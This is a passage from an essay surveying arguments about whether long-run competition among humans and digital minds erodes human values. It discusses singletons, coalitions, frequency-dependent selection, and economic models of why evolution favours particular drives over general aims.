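- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Groups sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves.
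- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defending territory is much easier than taking it, a community can ignore more competitive neighbours. Before farmers had ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there could live as they liked.

The defensive condition removes the need for everyone to agree. Assadi notes that people whose ideals put them at a competitive disadvantage might compete as hard as anyone for a time, then turn to those ideals once they were out of their competitors' reach. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies from one another, but only after tens of billions of years. The plan works only if people will put off their enjoyment for that long and still want the same things at the end.

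If an evolutionary future is bound to happen when all three conditions fail, its probability has a lower limit:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of those)

The formula gives only a lower limit because a world government might exist and still not restrain competition. Assadi gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. A person who gives each condition a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability at 12.5% or more. To bring the limit below 1%, they would need to be about 80% confident in each condition. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, so the overall probability is lower.

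The formula also relies on Alexander's premise. Unrestrained competition produces an evolutionary future, in Assadi's sense, only if it leads somewhere people would not have chosen to go. If most of what people care about helps them compete or barely hinders them, all three conditions could fail and the world might still turn out much as they wanted.

Assadi asks whether an evolutionary future would be a catastrophe. The researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve. By this standard, competition could be catastrophic even if it led to a good future, provided the best possible future was many times better. Assadi points out that fitness and moral worth are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume they always go together. He leaves open how good or bad the result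 would be.

### Changing the rewards

One of the two remedies Bostrom considers for a bad default is to stop purely competitive beings from arising. He rejects it because learning and new combinations of abilities could change what a mind wants even if copying introduced no errors. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Keeping everyone harmless might require a static society with no experiments, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself.

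His preferred remedy is to change the rewards so that beings with lives worth living can compete. A government could, for example, tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain whole. It need not suppress every other kind of agent, since unconscious robots that add to total wealth could be as useful to conscious beings as other species are to us.

A free market would probably not preserve what people value. Bostrom fears that more productive agents would seize property or manipulate the law, and that some people's descendants would stop wanting the good life. He also expects free-riding, because even if a million people all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, each knows their own contribution will make almost no difference and so spends the money on something else.

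In the household model, where idealists spend 5% of a subsistence income on their ideal, a subsidy can keep their share of the population from shrinking. Suppose they are a tenth of the population. The government taxes every other household 0.5% of a subsistence income and gives each idealist household 4.5%. Every household now bears the same net cost of 0.5%, so both groups grow equally fast and the idealists remain a tenth of the population.

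But the country now grows half a percentage point more slowly per generation than a neighbour with the same income and no idealists. After two hundred generations, the ratio of its population to the neighbour's will have fallen to about 37% of its starting value. Emulations might copy themselves within days, so for them two hundred generations could take only a few years. Bostrom argues, without these numbers, that if one country protects a costly way of life, selection reappears between countries. Governments that foresee this may drop the subsidy long before another country overtakes them.

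Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because only a singleton has no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion and wants a "Gardener" over the whole universe who tends human values.

A singleton might also emerge from a war. Bostrom imagines coalitions bidding for allies, and some beings who still value the good life joining the winning side. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those allies would remain safe. He thinks it would be better to reach the same agreement without fighting.

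Assadi doubts that even the best realistic effort would make value erosion much less likely. People worry about value erosion because they think competition has shaped history more than decisions have, and if they are right, they should not expect much from a decision to stop it. This is a good reason to be modest about what such a decision could achieve, but it is less decisive than it looks. Stone Age people could not have made a worldwide decision about farming, but later technology has made some worldwide agreements possible, such as the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

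Assadi also doubts that a world government would be safe, because it could become a tyranny more durable than any before it. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state would face no embarrassing comparisons with other countries and no competitors to punish it for stagnating. Bostrom also acknowledges the danger of permanent oppression, and says that even if a singleton is the only way out, what anyone should promote now is a separate question. Assadi suspects that multilateral coordination is more promising to encourage than world government, but it is difficult too, because countries hide their strength from one another and cannot easily bind themselves to keep a promise.

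### Would a singleton decay?

Hanson rejects this cure in *On Evolved Values*. He argues that stopping evolution, or slowing it greatly, would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and would work only until we met aliens who had kept evolving. He also thinks that in a changing universe, a civilisation that stopped changing would risk rotting, clinging to its old values while its influence shrank. Assadi reports that Hanson sees such rot in ageing organisms, legal systems, software and firms. A world government, with no rivals to keep it effective, might rot too.

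This is a strong objection to a frozen world, but Bostrom does not want one either. His singleton could permit new ideas, new kinds of mind and a good deal of competition, and would step in only when a development threatened its basic rules. It could even send colonists to other stars if it first learned how to give them and their offspring a lasting desire to obey those rules. Firms and cities that did badly could still fail, which would preserve much of the pressure that prevents decay.

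The authority at the top would not itself face competitive pressure, but people would compete for office and favour within it, and Hanson expects selection to adapt them to whatever wins that contest. Alexander describes kings as standing outside all competition, but one of his readers replies that a king depends on his generals and officials, and spends his reign trying not to lose his place to one of them. Bostrom's plan therefore needs an authority that can let nearly everything else change while its own aims stay fixed, perhaps for millions of years. Caplan's point about stability makes this harder. A regime can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than the rule "avoid only the changes that threaten us", so the singletons that last may be the stagnant ones that both Hanson and Bostrom want to avoid.

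### Whether the outcome is a loss

Hanson and Bostrom differ somewhat in what they expect. Hanson predicts minds that know they want descendants. Bostrom thinks humans in today's conditions might evolve such a wish, or just a strong dislike of contraception, and that the minds in his outsourcing scenario may vanish. Even if they agreed on every prediction, they could still disagree about whether the outcome would be a loss.

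In *Earth: A Status Report*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he is grateful to be a living, intelligent creature who often gets what he wants, and he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. The history of farming lends this some support. If foragers had been able to fix the future to their taste, there would be no cities, libraries or old churches. Most people today are glad to have these, though their forager ancestors might have thought they were not worth the sacrifice. People who want to fix the future now may be making the mistake those foragers would have made.

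Bostrom answers that winning a competition proves nothing about the winner's worth. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good outcome. Carlsmith similarly asks people who admire strength wherever it leads whether they would still admire it in a swarm of self-copying machines that was eating their mother. Hanson does not admire strength in this way. He argues that change is tolerable and that preventing it would require giving up too much.

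Our descendants' approval of their own way of life also wouldn't settle much. Selection would tend to produce beings who were satisfied with whatever life kept them competitive, so they might approve of almost anything. But their satisfaction would count for something if they felt it. Assadi suggests that competition might give digital workers more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. In a world of joyful workers, Hanson's descendants could be as grateful to be alive as he is, even if they had never heard a joke, whereas Bostrom's modules could not be grateful for anything.

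## The argument that competition produces cooperation and diversity

Nearly all of our ancestors lived close to subsistence, yet we keep friends, tell jokes and get angry at cheats. If Malthusian competition strips away everything that does not help a lineage grow, then either these behaviors help or the theory is wrong somewhere. Beren Millidge argued that these behaviors do help in a keynote talk in San Diego in December 2025, partly in reply to Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*. He thinks competition built most of what we value, so more competition would not simply wipe it out.

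Human history is only one case, and Bostrom's point about the lucky planets applies to it. Human history therefore proves that harsh competition can produce affection, but not that competition usually does.

### Drives, rules and slack

Millidge starts with drives that people share with many other mammals. An animal with friends gets help when in trouble. Play and curiosity push a learner to try things it otherwise wouldn't, and anger makes people punish cheats. He even defends envy, because a group whose members resent large gaps in power is harder for one of them to dominate.

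Societies build ideals such as duty, honour, justice and piety on top of these drives. Nobody is born knowing these ideals, so each generation has to teach them to the next. They become more abstract over time, until philosophers arrive at systems like utilitarianism. Millidge thinks these ideals spread because they let large groups trade and live together instead of fighting.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, describes how a habit of sharing could spread among foragers. Two generous foragers search different ground. One finds plenty and the other finds nothing, so they share and both live. When their luck later reverses, the second returns the favour. If two callous foragers had the same luck, the one who found nothing would die first, and the other would die when its own luck turned.

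To illustrate how large the advantage could be with invented numbers, suppose each forager comes home with nothing in one season out of five and starves without help. A forager living alone has about an 11% chance of surviving ten seasons. Two who always share starve only when both fail in the same season, which happens in one season out of twenty-five, so their chance is about 66%.

Sharing works here only because a good haul contains more food than one person can use. If it fed only the finder, a forager who gave it away would starve. Vallstrom emphasizes that extra food is worth less to people who already have plenty, so they lose little by giving it away. He predicts that people will cooperate more as they become richer and safer.

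Millidge is more pessimistic than Vallstrom about abundance. He says slack lets a population drift away from what selection had shaped, and since most changes to a well-tuned design are bad, the drift mostly produces oddities that nobody values. Both could be right, because Vallstrom is describing how abundance lets generous people act generously, while Millidge is describing what happens to generosity over many generations once it no longer affects who survives.

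But Millidge moves rather quickly from "bad for fitness" to "bad by our own standards". The rich church-restorer has chosen what to do with the money, whereas copying errors in genes have no purpose. A reader of Millidge's talk agreed that slack does not reliably produce good things, but added that neither competition nor any other natural force does. Someone who appears to be Millidge mostly accepted this, replying that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always do so.

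### Why one winner does not take everything

Alexander's island ends up with only one kind of rat. Millidge's counterexample is plankton, which live on sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean and compete fiercely, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. He gives four reasons why this doesn't happen:

- **Diminishing returns.** A wolf that can already catch most deer gains little from running faster still.
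- **Limited energy budgets.** An animal that puts its energy into speed has less left for armour, so no animal can be best at everything.
- **Niche construction.** Living things change their surroundings and so create new ways to make a living. A tree gives birds somewhere to nest and gives fungi wood to rot.
- **Frequency-dependent selection.** A strategy does worse as it becomes common, for instance because rivals adapt to counter it.

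A hypothetical example shows how frequency-dependent selection can preserve different values. In a coastal district, some families love home and farm the land, and each raises two children. Other families love travel and trade by sea. Traders get excellent prices when there are few of them, but each additional trader pushes prices down, so if traders are a share *p* of all families, each trading family raises 2.6 − 2*p* children. Children inherit their parents' tastes, and people marry others who share their own.

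| Traders' share of families | Children per trading family | Children per farming family |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 |

After ten generations, traders' share of families rises to about 26% if it starts at 10%, and falls to about 31% if it starts at 50%. Either way it approaches 30%, where both kinds of family just replace themselves. Everyone then lives at subsistence, and the love of travel and the love of home both persist.

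The idealists in the household model had no such protection, since they fell behind whether they were common or rare. Suppose some of the traders also love old churches and spend money on them. This love doesn't earn them better prices as it becomes rarer, so traders who don't care about churches gradually replace them. The same happens among the farmers. Frequency dependence protects a value only if that value leads people into a living that others have left open. Competition of this kind could preserve many different values and still remove most of the ones we care about.

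A commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that competition can also make products more similar by encouraging herding, and that it pushes values without a price out of people's decisions.

### Breaking even can be enough

A related argument is that selection for profit seems to have produced firms with habits that correlate with profit, rather than firms that calculate how to maximise it. Many firms set prices by adding a markup to their costs, partly because they don't know how demand would respond to a different price. They don't choose the profit-maximising price described in economics textbooks, at which one more sale would add as much to a firm's costs as to its revenue.

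Firms can also last without making much money. From 1945 to the end of the century, the world's airlines made a total net profit of 0.8% of revenue, and in the next decade they lost more than they had ever made. Yet they kept flying passengers and paying staff. On this view, selection mainly removes those who can't cover their costs, and there are many ways to cover them.

A firm need not be a maximiser to survive, but thin margins leave it very little to spend on anything else. Strong competition drives profits towards zero, and a firm that just breaks even is in the same position as a household at subsistence. An airline with a 1% margin cannot spend 5% of its revenue on restoring churches. Governments have also rescued failing airlines, and poor households can seldom count on that kind of help.

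Another part of the argument is that participants in a competition help decide what it rewards, as peahens do when they choose peacocks by their tails. If people in a poor district preferred to hire and marry those who restored churches, restoring churches would help a family grow.

Some preferences cannot change the rewards in this way. *Against Money Maximalism*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that it would be absurd for the loneliest person in a group at the cinema to pay the others for their company. Markets reward what people can pay for, and some of what we value most is not for sale. The people whose preferences set the rewards are also under selection. An employer who hires a restorer over a better worker loses money by doing so, and an employer near subsistence may not be able to keep doing it.

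### What cooperation needs

Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. He lists six and suggests ways digital minds might break four of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How digital minds might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can join together to restrain a bully | Gaps in ability may become enormous |
| Gains from trade | Both sides can come out ahead | Minds that each pursue one fixed goal for ever have less to trade |
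| A need to prevent cheating | Many of our values exist to deter cheats | Minds that can read each other's thoughts may make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | Probably not broken, since digital memories may be better |
| Communication | Groups can make agreements | Probably not broken, since minds may share thoughts directly |
| Limits on calculation | People need simple rules such as "do not steal" | Minds may be able to work out every case afresh |

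The condition about memory comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they meet only once, cheating scores higher whatever the other does. Now suppose each meeting is followed by another with probability *w*, and one player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. (Millidge recommends a forgiving version, though in the talk it starts by not cooperating.) Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − *w*), and one who always cheats expects 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The total for always cooperating is higher if *w* is more than one half.

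Equal power is harder to guarantee. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that coalitions can maintain it. In strategy games such as Civilization, land brings people and science, which bring more land, so a human player's lead over the game's own computer players keeps growing. Human opponents can anticipate this and join forces against a leader who might beat any one of them but not all of them together. Millidge expects AI systems to contain a leader in the same way unless it pulls ahead very fast, which he weakly leans toward thinking won't happen.

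These coalitions often settle into two evenly matched blocs, which may matter for the people inside them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can settle into a pattern that preserves their citizens' welfare. The argument holds only under certain conditions, such as when there are just two states.

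### Would we recognise the values?

Even if every condition holds, the values that evolve might be strange to us. One reader of Millidge's talk suggested that other tool-using social animals could have instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another saw affection as a spectrum, which starts with noticing that good things happen around certain companions. At the other end, it includes particular rituals and feelings, and a willingness to further a friend's interests within limits the culture sets.

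Millidge can reply that cooperation has evolved independently many times, so we should expect at least the simple kind of affection to reappear. But his argument gives much less reason to expect the elaborate kind, which is what most people would miss if friendship disappeared.

Machines might also cooperate with each other and leave humans out. One reader compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. Those traits are useful, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another reader pointed out that people learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and have treated other animals much worse. This objection is hard to answer because Millidge's argument makes equal power a condition for cooperation, and people, who think slowly and cannot copy themselves, may be very weak next to digital minds.

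Millidge offers some remedies. If most AI systems have aims that overlap with human ones, they will have good reason to band together against one that doesn't. People could also connect their brains to computers and join in. But people would have to arrange these remedies, and competition might undo them. He accepts that systems which spend some of their effort on helping humans could lose out to systems that spend it all on expansion. He adds that even random drift would mostly lead away from human values.

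### Copies, mergers and calculated friendship

A mind that can copy itself may not need friends. When it gets more computer chips, it can run copies of itself on them and send those copies to get more chips.

Millidge asks why the ancient Egyptians never conquered the world, and answers that a pharaoh had to rely on other people. A general sent to take new land might decide to become pharaoh himself, and officials might keep the taxes. A digital mind could instead send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. The obstacles that have kept empires small and left room for rivals might then largely disappear. This weakens his case for diversity, because the diminishing returns that limit empires come partly from people's difficulty in trusting one another.

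Separate minds might also merge, perhaps until only one is left. Millidge thinks others would join a larger mind only if it offered values they could share, much as liberal societies grew by letting people with different beliefs work together. A reader replied that minds don't need to share values to merge. If a mind that wants staples has 1% of the bargaining power, it can merge with one that wants paper clips, and the combined mind will care 1% about staples. If so, mergers would preserve values in proportion to the bargaining power of the minds that held them, whether or not the values were good.

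There are several reasons to doubt that minds would merge completely. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that minds and political communities always keep some internal division. Its evidence comes from minds that could not copy themselves exactly, but exact copies can diverge too. Millidge expects a problem like cancer, in which parts of a large mind start to reproduce for their own benefit. The large mind would need some way to find and stop them. Anger at cheats serves roughly this purpose in humans.

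The speed of light also limits how large a single mind can usefully be. Millidge estimates that a mind the size of the Earth could think about as fast as a person, while one spread around the Sun might have one thought every few minutes. Colonies at other stars would have to think independently, and their values could drift apart. So nearby minds might merge while distant ones remain different.

Another objection is that a clever agent can cooperate without caring about anyone. A reader of the talk distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People who are friendly because it is useful may calculate the benefit each time or act out of habit. The reader thought the habit was worth little more than the calculation, because people quickly drop habits that stop being useful, as a child soon stops asking their parents for lifts after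 learning to drive. Millidge accepts that minds with enough computing power might have no values in the usual sense and might just keep calculating the best time to betray their partners, though that time might never come.

One reply is that genuine caring can give people an advantage that calculation can't. If people can tell which partners would betray them when it became profitable, they will prefer partners who wouldn't. Minds that could read each other's thoughts would be very good at telling this, so caring might be more useful to them than it is to us. But they might also be able to make promises they could not break, for example by rewriting their own code. Such a promise would protect a partner as well as affection would, so affection would last only if it were easier to produce or to check.

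### Many drives or one aim

Malthusian pressure produced people who want food, company, play and revenge on cheats, and who mostly don't think about how many descendants they will have when they pursue these things. If Millidge is right about how values evolve, a long period of such pressure need not produce minds that want only descendants. Different ways of making a living could favour different sets of drives, and niche construction could keep adding new ones.

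Hanson agrees that evolution has worked like this so far, but he expects further evolution to produce an abstract wish for descendants. Whether it does depends largely on how hard it is for a mind to work out what will help its lineage. When this is hard, the mind may do better with a set of drives and rules. As calculation becomes easier, it loses less by dropping the rules and working out each case. Millidge's warning about minds that never stop calculating is then close to Hanson's prediction, though Millidge does not say that they would all be calculating for the sake of descendants.

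Very large minds could combine both patterns. Millidge notes that a bacterium has to do nearly everything, while a liver cell only has to do the work of a liver. Minds inside a larger mind could specialise just as narrowly and have much simpler drives than any human. The larger mind might still have a single general aim, which its parts would not need to share or even understand.

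## Whether selection favours general aims over particular drives

If selection favours only those who leave descendants, it is odd that people want so much else. They get hungry, fall in love and take pride in their work, often with no thought of children. Someone who wanted only descendants, and knew exactly how to get them, would eat, court and protect their reputation only when doing so helped the family line. Economists have built models to explain why humans have many particular drives instead. These models also indicate what would have to change before one general aim served a lineage better.

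### Ratings instead of rules

An animal could inherit a fixed rule for every choice it is likely to face, such as "take beetles before seeds". In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) compares this with inheriting a utility function, which rates each option so that the animal can take the higher-rated one. A hundred foods make 4,950 pairs, so the animal would need 4,950 rules but only 100 ratings. Comparing ratings takes some brainpower, so an animal with few choices may do better with rules.

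Ratings also help with choices that no ancestor faced. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001) studies a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. The levers could stand for two valleys where a forager has never hunted. The valleys are new, but a given amount of food has the same effect on the forager's expected offspring as it always did. A forager who inherits the right ratings for amounts of food, and visits the valleys many times, can do as well as possible by following a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does best whatever the valleys hold must produce choices that fit those ratings.

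This forager is very flexible about means, but it values food and never has to think about descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that it does not value children directly, with food as a way of getting them, because one lifetime produces too few children to learn from. In their example, option A gives two children two times in three and one child otherwise, while option B gives two children only one time in three. A parent who tries each option once and keeps whichever gave more, tossing a coin after a tie, ends up with the worse option a third of the time, while a parent with an inborn liking for A never does. Counting only births after the choice, the second parent's line grows about 7% faster each generation, so it doubles relative to the first in ten generations.

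Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores distinctions made in other evolutionary work that would give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. People learn many of their tastes from each other, so the split between inborn ratings and free choice is certainly too simple for them.

### Drives that make up for ignorance

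In the example of options A and B, a parent who wanted nothing but children, and was born knowing that A was better, would also choose A every time. So the argument needs a reason why tastes are easier to inherit than knowledge.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a reason why selection may favour particular drives over general aims. A small inherited change can make someone like carrots a little more, and the people whose taste for carrots serves them best leave more children. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a far more complicated set of changes. More brainpower would help, but brains use a lot of energy and large heads make childbirth dangerous.

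In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it rejects, with probability *q*. It sees imperfect signs of both probabilities and turns them into estimates, but it has to use the same method for every sign, however reliable the sign is. Let *δ* be its estimate of the difference *p* − *q*. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and an extra utility *y* from the act of eating, so it eats when *y* + *δ* is above zero. Selection favours the value of *y* at which

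*E*[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0.

The taste for eating should leave the agent undecided exactly when eating and going without are equally good on average. If the agent's own estimates already do this, the best *y* is zero, and the agent does best by wanting only the final result.

In one of their examples, eating gives a chance of success anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it precisely. Going without always gives a one in three chance, but the agent's information about this is pure noise, so it often thinks it can safely miss a meal. The best *y* is then one third. An agent with no taste for eating succeeds 50% of the time, one with the best taste about 52.5%, and one that knew everything about 55.6%. The drive therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost to ignorance.

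Because the drive corrects an error, its strength need not match the importance of the act. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex, and know what leads to it, need no separate taste for courtship. But the urge to blink soon becomes irresistible, presumably because people have never had good reason to think it better not to blink.

The same reasoning explains some stubborn fears. Suppose one in every thousand trips across a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite, and the traveller notices nothing on the other 999. A poisonous mushroom kills two in every thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but most people who try it fall ill and learn to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no such warning, and has about a 63% chance of dying within a thousand crossings. Samuelson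 and Swinkels conclude that selection should make us fear the snake even when we think we know better.

How strong should such drives be? Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give a formula for a simple case. Let *F* be the number of offspring, *x* what the individual does, and *s* what its ancestors' experience favours. The best utility function is

*U* = *F* − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] (*x* − *s*)²,

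where *λ* is the precision of the inherited information as a share of the total, with the individual's own observations making up the rest. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty for departing from *s* has a weight of one ninth. If *λ* is 0.9, it has a weight of nine. A pure wish for offspring is best only in the limiting case where inherited information is worthless by comparison.

They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers there worry more about polar bears than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger in total because hikers have to cross so many. An inborn fear of large animals with fangs rarely misleads, because there is hardly ever a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reason to cross a river, and judging the current from the bank is a better guide than any inherited fear.

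Drives that come from culture may work in the same way. In *Preferences as Heuristics*, Mohlin and Rigos (2024) model people who make occasional mistakes and can develop a taste for or against an act. A taste for the act makes them less likely to neglect it when it would benefit them, but more likely to do it when it would not, and the best taste balances these two errors. In the model, people dislike lying more in societies where lies are more likely to be discovered, and people who judge every act perfectly develop no such tastes.

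### When the case for drives weakens

These models explain the wants people have now and do not forecast future ones. But they suggest that selection should favour built-in drives less as people understand causes better, and more when surroundings are stable or deliberation takes more time and effort.

The trouble with learning from one's own children affects a parent who learns alone, but someone with access to the records of a million births can compare options A and B without trying either. Reasoning is less useful to a creature whose food, enemies and mates have stayed the same for ten thousand generations, because the tastes it inherits already fit its surroundings closely. Reasoning also takes time, and even a well-informed creature can miss a meal or be killed by a snake while it decides what to do.

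The implications for the slowly changing future that Hanson describes are less clear. Slow change would make inherited tastes more accurate, but a civilisation that had already made most of the important discoveries would also reason more accurately. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the strength of the best drives depends only on how precise these two kinds of information are relative to each other, so it would stay the same if both became ten times as precise. But a mind that ignored those drives would then lose only a tenth as much, so a pure wish for descendants could survive more easily even where it was not the best design.

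### Familiar and strange conditions: an illustration

In an example with invented numbers, one lineage has a specific drive, such as a passion for hunting one kind of deer, which brings each member a payoff of 1 in familiar conditions and 0.4 in strange ones. A rival lineage has a general aim. Its members lose some of the payoff by stopping to work out what to do, and they get 0.85 in both conditions. If strange conditions occur a fraction *f* of the time, the drive yields 1 − 0.6*f* on average, so the general aim does better when *f* is above 25%.

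Now suppose that nobody with a payoff below 0.5 survives, and that all members of a lineage meet strange conditions at the same time, as in a drought. The first drought kills every hunter. If droughts come once in a hundred generations on average, the drive has an average payoff of 0.994, far above its rival's, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations. The drive eventually dies out, however rare droughts are. If every payoff triples, the hunters get 1.2 in a drought and survive.

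The table shows how often strange conditions must occur for the general aim to win in the long run, assuming each lineage grows in proportion to its payoffs.

| | Members meet strange conditions separately | Members meet them together |
|---|---|---|
| Rich (every payoff tripled) | more than 25% of the time | more than 18% |
| Poor (payoffs below 0.5 are fatal) | more than 15% | any positive frequency |

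In the top row, the general aim's advantage comes from variability alone. Shared bad times lower the threshold because they shrink the whole lineage at once, and every later generation starts from the smaller number. Poverty lowers the threshold further, and when bad times are shared, a poor lineage without a general aim dies out. Wealth could weaken selection more than the table shows. If payoffs above 1 produced no extra successors, all the tripled payoffs would produce the same number of successors, and selection would favour neither lineage.

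A general aim can take a long time to become an advantage. Over fifty generations of familiar conditions, the ratio of hunters to rivals would grow more than three-thousandfold. In a crowded world, the rivals might die out before the first drought, when their general aim would have helped them.

A lineage can also survive rare bad years without any general aim. Robson's survey describes squirrels that must gather nuts for a winter that may be short or long. Those that gather enough for a long winter have a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn. Those that gather only enough for a short one have a 3/4 chance, but the first long winter kills them all. The type that does best in the long run is one in which each squirrel's habit is set at random. If long winters come one year in a hundred, each squirrel of this type has a 3% chance of storing enough for one. A long winter kills most of them, but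 a few always survive.

The hunters could do the same. Suppose a few of them, chosen by chance at birth, have an opposite drive that yields 1 in strange conditions and 0.4 in familiar ones. In the poor world, the usual drive is fatal in strange conditions and the opposite drive is fatal in familiar ones. Even there, the best mixture of the two drives outgrows the general aim as long as strange conditions occur less than about 4% of the time. Selection therefore favours the general aim only when such disasters are more frequent.

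### Abstraction, substitutes and changing wants

"General and flexible" can mean that an aim is abstract, that its holder accepts substitutes, or that the holder's wants change with conditions. The models treat these properties very differently.

The claim that selection favours abstract aims has the weakest support. An abstract wish for descendants helps reproduction only in a mind that understands causes well, and even then a particular drive may do as well in stable conditions. People can also pursue something general without wanting it for its own sake. Rayo and Robson give money as the clearest example of something people want as a means. A merchant may pursue money because it buys food, comfort and admiration, while everything he wants for its own sake is particular. Selection could favour great skill at pursuing wealth without changing what people want for its own sake.

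The case for accepting substitutes is much stronger. In a second model, Robson and Robalino describe a forager that divides its time among several foods and several places to look for them. The places change too fast for a fixed choice between them to evolve, but the forager can see where each food is plentiful. If it inherits a scale for how much of one food makes up for the lack of another, it can adjust when a food becomes scarce.

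In the deer-hunting example, this kind of flexibility might be all the lineage needs. If hunters will eat rabbit in a drought, their payoff in strange conditions might rise from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to survive. They still get 1 in familiar conditions because they do not stop to deliberate, so they do better than hunters with the general aim unless strange conditions occur more than about 32% of the time, even if everyone meets those conditions together. But a readiness to substitute helps only where one thing can replace another. Food cannot make up for a lack of water, and a traveller who sets aside his fear of snakes to shorten his walk may die of a snakebite.

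There is also some support for the idea that selection favours wants that shift with conditions. Robson imagines an animal that can register an option only as "high" or "low" and has to guess when both options register the same. It makes the fewest mistakes when the dividing line sits in the middle of what is usually on offer, where it chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. If conditions worsen and nine offers in ten fall below the line, it chooses wrongly 41% of the time, so it does better if the line moves down. Certain neurons in monkeys' brains behave similarly. They respond to whichever of two rewards the monkey prefers, so they can respond to a reward in one pair but not in another.

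Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that people who foresee how experience will change their wants may make distorted choices between present and future. For example, someone who expects to get used to a good harvest might see less point in working for one. Robson and Samuelson suggest that selection may have reduced this problem by separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience afterwards.

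The rule that governs the shifts can be rigid. Rayo and Robson mention that monkeys are born without a fear of snakes but quickly learn it by watching a frightened monkey, while teaching them to fear flowers is much harder. The readiness to learn that particular fear seems to be inborn. Such a monkey adjusts well to the dangers its ancestors met but may adjust poorly to new ones.

### Selecting a result without an aim

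Selection can reliably produce individuals who leave many descendants without making them want descendants. In Robson's theorem about the two valleys, the successful forager's utility function must be implicit "in a revealed preference sense". An observer could work it out from the forager's choices, whatever the forager thinks or feels. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that moths have something like a taste for flying towards light, perhaps because it brings them into useful contact with other moths. A moth could have this taste without wanting the contact.

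Useful behaviour may not depend on wants. A person who hates snakes and a person who overestimates how often snakes bite will both avoid swamps where snakes live. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* uses the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations to separate the preferences that guide an organism from the reproductive ends they serve. It then suggests that selection may have shaped other parts of decision-making as well as preferences.

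Contraception shows that people's aims can differ greatly from the reproductive result that selection favours. Rayo and Robson note that people now readily give up expected offspring for other things. Humans have long known where babies come from, but this knowledge has not been enough to make them want as many as possible. It has mostly helped them satisfy their existing drives with less sacrifice. Robson thinks that such drives arose before much intelligence did, because many of the brain's reward centres lie in its oldest parts. If so, reasoning developed to serve drives that already existed.

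Further selection could correct this mismatch by making people want descendants in the abstract, as Hanson predicted in 2021, or just by making them fonder of babies. The second change looks easier. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection works well through small adjustments, such as liking steak a little more. Becoming fonder of babies is such an adjustment, whereas adding a concept of descendants that guides every other choice is a much larger change.

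Suppose one family line wants descendants and another loves holding babies. They may have equally large families for centuries, and during that time selection favours neither. Then someone invents a doll so lifelike that holding it is just as satisfying. The baby-lovers who buy dolls have fewer children, while those who find the dolls creepy go on having large families. After some generations the line consists of people who love babies and dislike dolls, and they have as many children as the line that wants descendants.

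An abstract aim has a lasting advantage only if new substitutes for children keep appearing faster than small changes in taste can counter them. That may be true of the last two centuries, but not of the slowly changing future that Hanson expects.

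## What models of selection say about patience, risk and regard for others

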